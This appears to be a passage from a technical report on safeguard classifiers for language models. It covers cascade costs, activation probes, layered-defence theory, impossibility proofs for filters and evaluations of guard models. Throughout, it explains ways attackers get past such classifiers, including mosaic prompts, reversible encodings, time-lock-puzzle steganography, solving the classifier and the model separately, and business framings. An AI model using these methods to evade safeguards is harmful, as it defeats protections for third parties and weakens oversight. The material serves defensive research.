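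With separate input and output classifiers, either one can block an exchange, so an attacker must get past both. In a cascade, the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. This helps harmless users, because a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal. But an attacker who gets past the small classifier also avoids the large one, which checks only the exchanges that the small one flags.

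The first stage therefore has to be very suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal red-teaming, and it then passed on about 10% of ordinary traffic. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange, and e is the share of traffic that goes on to the second stage, then:

**average cost = c₁ + e × c₂**

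The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one. Taking c₂ as 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of that average because it ran on everything.

The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from the newer second-stage classifier, which would have used three times less computation than the old one even if it ran alone.

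### Reading the target model's activations

The first stage can use less computation if it reuses work that the target model has already done. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the text so far. The model normally discards them once it has finished. An activation probe uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful.

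In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested detectors that reuse the target model's internal representations. Simple probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the target model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining the target model's final layer as a detector worked better, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the target model's size.

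The probe in the 2026 system is linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

**z_t = W · ψ_t + b**

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, taken from every layer and joined end to end, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A positive z_t indicates harm and a negative one harmlessness. The logistic function σ turns z_t into a probability. Probes that read fewer layers miss more attacks.

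A single odd token can produce a high probe score in a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that the probe would raise an alarm only if the scores stayed high. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

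**Weighting the loss.** Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. At the opening, an ordinary loss penalises the probe for a low score in that conversation and for a high score in the other. The probe does best under this loss by scoring the opening at 50%. A probe that scored harmless openings this high would be useless for screening live traffic.

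Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most of the weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. If z̄_t is the smoothed score, then:

**weight of token t = exp(z̄_t / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all scored tokens**

A small τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and a large one spreads it evenly. They used τ = 1. The table shows the effect on an invented exchange with only two scored positions. The opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 3.

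| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | 1.53 | 3.05 |

When the exchange turns harmful, the probe was right to score the opening as harmless and the later passage as harmful. Equal weights still penalize it heavily for the opening, while the new weights almost ignore that position. When the exchange is harmless, the later score is a false alarm, and the new weights make it account for nearly all of the penalty. This suits a streaming system, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a good answer.

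Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. The combination also beat the running-maximum method from the 2025 output classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues tried on the probe.

### The final score

In the production system, the probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

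**final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score**

These are raw scores like z, so they can be negative. Suppose the system blocks anything above 0 (the threshold and scores here are invented). A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give 0.65, so the system blocks the exchange even though the classifier rated it more likely harmless than harmful. With a classifier score of −4 the total is −0.7, and the answer goes through. Neither score alone decides the outcome at this stage. The probe still determines which exchanges get there, so an attack that keeps the probe score low enough avoids the classifier altogether.

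### What each design costs

To show how little a probe costs, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Google's open Gemma models. They take Gemma 3 27B to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

**2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token**

A separate classifier built from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many as the activation probe needs. Even a probe ten times larger would add almost no compute.

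The four systems compare as follows, with Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the older design set at 100%.

| System | Relative computation |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% |

The last figure follows from the one above it. In the cascade, the second stage handled 10% of traffic and took about 23% of the computation, or 6.4 of the 27.8 points. With the probe, the first stage adds almost no computation and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The total therefore falls to 6.4 × 5.5 ÷ 10, or about 3.5 points.

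Anthropic advertises a 40-fold saving in compute compared with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The saving is about 29-fold compared with the older pair of classifiers.

None of these percentages is a share of the target model's own cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the classifiers' cost at roughly 1% of the target model's for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first published system. The two figures involve different target models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a larger model. The 23.7% is also an estimate from Anthropic's prices, based on 1,000 real exchanges with an average input of about 19,300 tokens and an average answer of about 600. A product with short questions and long answers would have a different overhead.

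### Do the probe and the classifier miss different attacks?

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two external classifiers, the Haiku 4.5 classifier and a smaller one, on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. They used only exchanges from people whose attempts had never been used in classifier training, and set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and slightly more than the Haiku one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

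The combination of the probe and the Haiku classifier performed best. It clearly outperformed the two external classifiers combined, which cost more to run and were only modestly better together than either was alone.

A second classifier adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first. To see whether such overlap explained the result, the researchers measured how similarly each pair of classifiers ranked the jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The external classifiers process the text from scratch, while the probe uses the target model's processing of it.

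The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the combinations' results. This probably doesn't matter much for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well. A bigger limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance and weren't written to beat this probe. Two detectors can miss different existing attacks and still share a weakness that a new attack could exploit.

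A little evidence on that comes from another problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an attack tuned against a probe halved the share of injections that the probe caught but barely affected a separate text classifier.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Outside researchers can't easily repeat Anthropic's comparison because it requires Claude's activations, but Google DeepMind has built similar probes for its own models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. These probes judge only the input, so they can't use the model's answer to interpret a disguised request.

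Their main difficulty was handling long prompts. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 9,000 to an average over the whole text. Looking only at the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a very long harmless prompt almost certainly contains something that looks harmful. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes below on short prompts and tested them on long ones.

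| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The design in the last row resembles Anthropic's smoothing, where an alarm at any point can also trigger action. Anthropic cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens when it tested its probe on fixed attacks, so the good result doesn't show how well the probe works on very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also fixed the problem by training on long prompts directly, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

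Google's cascade uses the probe's score differently from Anthropic's. A very low score lets the prompt through and a very high one counts as a detection, without a second check in either case. Only prompts with scores in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a classifier. Kramár and colleagues found that this cascade could make fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

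The error score counted one false alarm on ordinary traffic as much as ten missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and Google wanted almost no interference with normal users. A system tuned this way can have a low error score and still miss many attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%. The researchers state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

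### A probe works for only one target model

Unlike an external classifier, a probe can't be reused on a new target model, because its weights are specific to one model's activations. Anthropic's experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and needs a probe trained on that model's activations. Training a probe takes few resources, and about a quarter of Anthropic's exchange data was enough. A company that rents a model through an online service can't add a probe unless the provider exposes the activations.

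The developer also has to test each new probe, because the same method can give very different protection on different models. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested probes on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, using plainly worded harmful requests and versions that an automated search had optimised to make the target model comply.

| Safeguard | Vicuna: plain | Vicuna: optimised | Llama 2: plain | Llama 2: optimised |
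|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 89% blocked | 0% blocked | 94% blocked | 49% blocked |
| Separate guard model | 98% blocked | 96% blocked | 98% blocked | 96% blocked |

The guard model's results didn't depend on the target model, because it doesn't use the target's internals. The probe's results varied with the target, and on Vicuna it caught most plain requests but none of the optimised ones.

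On Vicuna, the attack moved the probe's scores into the range it gave to harmless prompts. One reason to expect this, suggested by Alotaibi and Ahmed, is that safeguards that depend on the same target model may fail together when an input pushes that model away from its safe behaviour. The result bears on Anthropic's claim that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations.

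Their probes were much simpler than Anthropic's, each reading a single layer of a small model from 2023, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's probe would fail in the same way. But Anthropic's correlation result doesn't rule that out either, because it compares the probe with an external classifier, whereas an attacker has to get past both the probe and the target model. If the same trick tends to work on both, the probe will miss the attacks that the target complies with, and those attacks will never reach the external classifier.

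## What theory says about adding a classifier to a model

An attack on a guarded system has to make the target model comply and also get past the classifier. The chance that it does both is:

**P(attack succeeds) = P(target model fails) × P(classifier misses, given that the target model has failed)**

The second factor differs from the miss rate that a developer measures by testing a classifier on its own. That test can include many requests that the target model would have refused anyway, whereas the second factor counts only requests that the target model failed to refuse.

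If the target model and the classifier each fail on 20% of attempts, attacks can succeed between 0% and 20% of the time, depending on how much their failures overlap.

| How the failures relate | Classifier's miss rate once the target has failed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 4% |
| Always coincide | 100% | 20% |
| Never overlap | 0% | 0% |

If the classifier and the target model always fail on the same requests, the classifier blocks only what the model would have refused, so it adds no protection. This could happen if neither had learned to recognise harm in some unusual encoding. Their failures might never overlap if any disguise heavy enough to fool the classifier also kept the model from understanding the request.

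### Why failures tend to overlap

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that nobody says how much protection each layer of defence adds, although everyone recommends using layers. The usual way to estimate the chance that every layer fails is to multiply their failure rates, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on ordinary software and, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

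Two defences can have overlapping failures even without a shared flaw, because some attacks are better than others. Suppose half of all attempts are crude and never beat either defence, while each skilful attempt has a 40% chance of beating each defence, independently. Each defence then fails on 20% of all attempts. Both fail together on 8% (half of 40% × 40%), which is twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their average failure rates.

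Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks on AI agents miss the same actions. The checks are meant to stop agents from doing damage, such as deleting a company's database, and the test included 560 actions they should have blocked. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% of these actions, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss 1.4%, and they missed 1.3%. Two language models that each missed 10.5% would miss 1.1% together under the same assumption, but they missed 5.2%.

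Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

**equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates)**

For the two language models, this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added the equivalent of roughly a third of an independent layer. For the patterns and the judge together, it is about 2.1.

A target model and its guard model are also both language models, which is a reason to expect some overlap in their errors. The comparison with Yang's judges is loose, though, because those judges all read the same action, while an output classifier reads a different text from the one that fooled the target.

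Yang also found that a check's accuracy on its own poorly predicts how much it helps when added to other checks. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught a few that such a panel had missed.

### Averages and attackers

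Safety engineers often picture layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this picture to AI and examines whether different safety techniques have the same weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cautions that the approach focuses on preventing accidents. An attacker can search for a way past every layer and reuse it.

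A system with a 4% attack success rate therefore has limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. The rate could also be 4% because one trick makes up 4% of the test attempts and always works, while all the others fail. An attacker who knows that trick, or learns it from someone else, needs only one attempt.

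A determined attacker may still beat a system that had a measured attack success rate of zero. If 1 in 167 attempts succeeds, a test of 500 random attempts has about a 5% chance of finding no successes.

### Searching for both solutions at once or one at a time

A second defence can greatly increase the cost of a search. Suppose 1 attempt in 50 beats the target model and 1 in 200 gets past the classifier. If the failures are independent and the attacker has to beat both with the same attempt, he needs on average:

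**50 × 200 = 10,000 attempts**

If he can find a solution to each component separately and then combine the two in one message, he needs about:

**50 + 200 = 250 attempts**

The difference grows with every layer. A third defence that lets through 1 attempt in 100 would raise the first figure to a million and the second to only 350.

The larger figure assumes that getting past the classifier and beating the target are independent. If every attempt that gets past the classifier also beats the target, the attacker needs only about 200 attempts, even without separating the two problems.

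The smaller figure requires the attacker to know which component stopped him, because otherwise he can't tell when he has solved one of them. It also assumes that the two solutions still work when combined. A passage that calms the classifier might distract the target model from the question, for example. Suppose a solution for the target works alongside the classifier solution only one time in ten. The attacker can keep the classifier solution, which cost 200 attempts, and try new target solutions with it, at 50 attempts to find each one and one more to test the combination:

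**200 + 10 × (50 + 1) = 710 attempts**

That is nearly three times the number without interference, but still far below 10,000. McKenzie and colleagues built an attack that uses this principle, and they recommend making all refusals look alike so that an attacker can't tell which component to work on. Hiding the source of a refusal helps less if the attacker can practise on a similar classifier of his own.

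### Filters that judge meaning

The calculations so far take each component's failure rate as given. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that filters which judge a text by its meaning, as safeguard classifiers do, can't be perfect.

Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can determine for every possible computer program whether its behaviour is acceptable, unless the policy accepts all behaviour or none. A filter therefore can't correctly judge every program that might appear in a request or an answer.

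The theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also rules out only a perfect filter. Antivirus software has the same limitation and is still useful, and a cautious filter can block any program it can't assess, though this causes more false alarms.

The second argument applies to answers of limited length and needs four assumptions:

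- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user can decode the result.
- The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know the code.
- A forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded, because the user can recover it.

For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A filter therefore can't rule out that a harmless-looking recipe is an encoded weapon design. Under these assumptions, the only consistent policies are to permit every answer or to permit none.

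Many of the codes in this proof would be useless to an attacker. A code that turns a specific weapon design into a specific recipe must contain the design, so anyone who could write the code already has what they want. Glukhov and colleagues note that a real attacker would need a code that works without knowing the answer in advance, such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like nonsense, which a classifier can learn to flag. The target model must also apply the code without mistakes, and Glukhov and colleagues doubted that the models of 2023 could do this reliably without tools.

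The result also doesn't cover a filter that sees the request and the answer together, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. An exchange classifier can read the user's instructions for the secret code. Anthropic's input classifier, which was trained to flag any attempt to teach the target model such a code, blocks the same attack at the input.

Filtering is much easier when the forbidden content is a short list of exact strings. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a simple program searched a model's answers for known secrets. No secret leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. Such a program could still miss an encoded secret. A safeguard classifier has no list of exact strings to search for, because there are countless ways to word instructions for a weapon.

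### Harmful goals in harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument applies to any filter that checks each conversation separately, however well it interprets the text. An attacker who wants malicious software can ask for its parts in different conversations, each as an ordinary programming task, and then assemble them. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts.

Even an output filter that permits only two different answers can leak anything. The attacker tells the model to use one answer for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. This works only if the model follows such instructions exactly and the input filter lets them through. It is also slow, because a page of 3,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 24,000 requests, which a developer who monitors accounts could notice.

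In its ordinary form, a mosaic prompt attack requires an attacker who knows how to divide the goal and combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that will output any letter of the alphabet. An attacker could assemble any forbidden text from those letters, but only by already knowing what to write. Mosaic prompts therefore help an expert who wants to save time more than a novice who lacks the overall plan, unless the model also supplies the plan.

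The follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), measures how much an attacker can infer about a forbidden answer from a series of permitted ones. It describes a defence that limits this leakage by randomising responses and shows that stronger guarantees against leakage make the model less useful.

A user who splits a harmful goal into harmless questions can get past the target model's refusal training as well as a classifier, because both handle the questions one at a time. This is a reason to monitor users across conversations, as Glukhov and colleagues suggest, but not to prefer refusal training to a classifier.

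### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Safeguard classifiers are usually smaller than their target models. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set and slow to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver starts with a number r, squares it t times in a row, and finds the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes:

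**solution = r^(2^t) mod n**

Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, even with extra processors.

With toy values of r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, a solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, and gets 16. The person who set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16. In the proof, t is large enough that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not.

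The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits, which he hides in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model chooses at random among plausible words as it writes, and the attacker uses the digits to determine those choices. The resulting prompt reads like any other that the language model might have written. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

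This result depends on the following assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe.
- The filter runs much faster than the target model.
- The filter has to let ordinary prompts through.
- The target model performs all of the decoding and then obeys the request.

The last is the least realistic. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists by constructing one, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. Ordinary training would not obviously teach a chat model to recover digits from someone's choice of words and then carry out a long series of exact squarings. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

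Stronger results have also been proved for a model that cooperates with the attacker through a secret or published key. No filter with a practical amount of computing time can then detect the harmful prompts, even if it has more time than the model. This might matter for a model that someone has tampered with, but it is less relevant to a developer protecting its own model from outsiders.

The theorem about output filters covers filters with more computing time than the model, but it needs an unusual definition of harm, in which an output is harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the proof and shows that the proof constructs both the model and the measure of harm. The filter cannot use this measure.

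Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They give a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers as an example of a hard case. Instructions for making a nerve agent are usually much easier to recognise as harmful, because the attacker has to be able to follow them.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals. Activation probes have that access. If the target model has decoded a hidden request, its activations might reveal the request even when the prompt looks innocent. Their proof leaves open whether a probe would succeed.

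*Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024) argues that a weaker model can't catch every jailbreak of a stronger one, a claim close to Wei and colleagues' case for safety-capability parity. For example, a model that can't read Tamil will miss an attack written in Tamil. Rao and colleagues tested this with three jailbreaks translated into Tamil. Three models responded to each one, and each model then judged all nine responses. GPT-4o judged seven correctly, a Llama model with extra Tamil training two, and plain Llama 2 none.

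Nine responses are too few to establish much, and Rao and colleagues label the paper a work in progress. GPT-4o made both of its mistakes when judging its own responses, so a classifier as capable as its target may not be enough either. The argument also holds only if a classifier must understand an attack to stop it. A classifier that can't read Tamil could block all Tamil text, which would stop the attack but also shut out Tamil speakers.

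Rao and colleagues also claim that no perfect jailbreak classifier can exist for some models, but their proof seems to have a gap. They take the most powerful model that attackers can jailbreak and add a perfect classifier to it. They say that the new system is more powerful, which contradicts the assumption that the first model was the most powerful. But attackers can't jailbreak the new system, so the first model can still be the most powerful one that they can jailbreak.

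*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) combines similar theory with tests on current models. Giving the filters more computation lowered the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because the rate could have levelled off there because of the particular filters Dutt tested. The tests also show filters reducing harm, which is consistent with all of these theorems.

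### Older work on detecting attacks

Image recognition researchers had a similar debate before language models became common. An adversarial example is an image with changes, often too small to see, that make a classifier mislabel it. Labelling such images correctly proved very difficult, so several groups built detectors to reject them instead.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know there was a detector, the second knew its design and could train a copy but had no access to the detector itself, and the third knew everything about it.

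Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner tested them with a stronger attack than the designers had used. Against the attacker who knew everything, five added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple images.

One detector caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know treated the classifier and the detector as a single system and searched for an image that fooled both. He succeeded every time, and had to change the image only about 10% more than he would have without the detector. Copying worked nearly as well, succeeding 98% of the time. Detectors that were themselves neural networks performed worst.

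The most successful detector ran the image classifier many times with random parts switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They then changed what the attack optimised and it succeeded 98% of the time, so testing with only the first attack would have made the system look much safer than it was. On one set of colour photographs, the changes to the images had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

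These results only partly carry over to safeguard classifiers. The strongest attacks used the detector's internal calculations, which users of a commercial chatbot can't see. An image attacker also needs only a wrong label, while someone seeking weapon instructions needs a long and correct answer. But safeguard classifiers, like the image detectors, can do worse against an adaptive attacker than against existing attacks.

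*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt many claims about detectors. If a detector is reliable when an attacker can change an image by up to a distance ε, then it is possible to build a classifier that labels images correctly when the attacker can change them by up to ε/2.

The construction runs the detector on an altered image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the label that comes with it. If not, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because the original image, which the detector accepts, is within ε/2. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, where the detector is reliable, so the label is correct.

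Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one.

Tramèr applied this result to 14 published detectors and found that the reported accuracy of 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best existing classifier had 30% accuracy at that size. The designers probably hadn't tested their detectors against strong enough attacks.

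The proof needs a true measure of distance, in which going from A to C is never longer than going through B, and a limit on how far the attacker can change an input. Jailbreaks meet neither condition, because an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt and no agreed scale measures the size of the change. The classifier in the proof is also too slow to use, since it may have to search an enormous number of images, so a detector could still be the only practical option. Even where Tramèr's proof applies, rejecting an input protects against changes twice as large as labelling it correctly does.

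His reasoning is still a useful check on claims about safeguard classifiers. A developer with a near-perfect jailbreak detector could make a model refuse jailbreaks almost perfectly by turning every alarm into a refusal. Anyone who reports such a detector should therefore be able to explain why detection was so much easier than training the model to refuse. There may be a good reason, such as the classifier being able to see the finished answer or having only one narrow topic to learn.

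### What theory leaves to measurement

These results don't predict how much a particular classifier will add to a particular model. That depends first on how often the classifier misses attacks that succeed against the model. It also matters why the two miss the same attacks. If they have the same weakness, a differently trained classifier could help. If some attacks are better disguised, the developer may need a more capable one. Yang tried to separate these causes for the language-model judges but couldn't. The estimated share of this overlap due to difficult cases ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on the method.

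A separate classifier makes it easier to control the feedback an attacker gets. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) treats each reply as a source of information about how to break the model. In its experiments on seven models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. They needed about a hundred if they also saw the model's scores for possible next words, and a few dozen if they saw its full reasoning. A classifier that reveals only whether it blocked a message gives away at most one bit of information per attempt. The experiments covered other attacks as well as jailbreaks, so the figures indicate the scale of the effect more than the number of queries needed to break any one product.

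The gap in ability between the classifier and the target also needs measuring. A larger classifier from the same family as the target might decode obscure encodings that a small one misses, but it might also share more of the target's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself.

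## Tests on fixed sets of prompts

The simplest way to measure a classifier is to collect prompts in advance, run each one through it once and count the mistakes. Researchers can test a whole guarded system in the same way. If the classifier blocks a prompt, nobody rewords it and tries again. Because the prompts are fixed, the test is easy to run and repeat, and researchers can compare two classifiers on exactly the same prompts. The result depends heavily on who chose the prompts and who labelled them.

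### Anthropic's test of its first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built their test around ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined jailbreak techniques, taken from published research and their own red-teaming, with text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. The main result comes from 5,681 prompts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, including some designed to get past classifiers.

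Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own gave harmful answers to 86% of the attempts. With an input and an output classifier, the figure fell below 5%, and Anthropic's announcement gives it as 4.4%. (The announcement also speaks of 10,000 prompts, more than the paper's held-out set contains.) The two rates give an estimate of how often the classifiers miss an attack that has already beaten the model:

**4.4% ÷ 86% ≈ 5.1%**

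These classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The extra refusals amount to about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations sampled, too few to be statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives below set limits. This makes the result look better, but probably not by much, since they had only two thresholds to adjust. Their scoring was fairly strict on the system, because an answer could count as harmful if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, whereas their human red-teamers had to reach half the unguarded model's score.

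Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the prompts from that red-teaming. The model alone gave harmful answers to about 14%, adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training answered only 16%, probably because the red-teamers had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers. An improved set of classifiers did better on the same prompts, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the replay favoured the newer classifiers because the red-teamers had been trying to beat the older ones.

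### Familiar prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It correctly classified 91.0% of the 1,300 prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts written for the study.

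Young suspects benchmark contamination, in which test prompts or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. The comparison can't establish this, partly because the two sets have different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set includes 500 harmless conversations, while only 10 of the new prompts are harmless. A guard model that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

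Young's totals allow a rough recalculation for harmful prompts alone. The last column gives ranges because the totals don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
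| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent decline comes from the sets' different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's decline is real, and far larger than the 8.2-point margin of error that Young gives for the new prompts.

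Young treats Granite Guardian's small gap as a sign that the model generalises well. However, a model that flagged half of all prompts at random would have no gap, and Granite Guardian wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts. It was also one of two models that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

The difficulty of the new prompts could explain much of the remaining difference. Prompts in JailbreakBench, one of the public sources, mostly ask for harmful things openly, whereas many of the new prompts present the request as business or research. Across all ten models, 87% of the harmful prompts with a business framing got through, compared with 8% to 24% in the JailbreakBench categories. Some of the labels are also debatable. One new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), and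 letting it through isn't obviously a mistake.

Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour attack styles expected to succeed, and that the gap could reflect unfamiliar styles rather than memorised prompts. A better test of contamination would use new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty. If Qwen3Guard did as well on those as on the public prompts, contamination would be an unlikely explanation. Under either explanation, the public score overstated how well the model handles unfamiliar requests, which matters to a developer choosing a guard model.

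Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly. *TRACE* (2026) surveys guard models and lists 1.19 million in-house training examples for Qwen3Guard and in-house training data of unstated size for Llama Guard 4.

A score can also overstate generalisation even when no test examples have leaked into the training data. *RSafe* (2025) trained a guard model on about 10,000 examples from the training portions of six public datasets, then measured its effectiveness on the test portions of the same six. This is normal practice, and the test examples can all be new to the model. But they share their sources and labelling rules with the training examples, so the score mainly reflects performance on similar examples.

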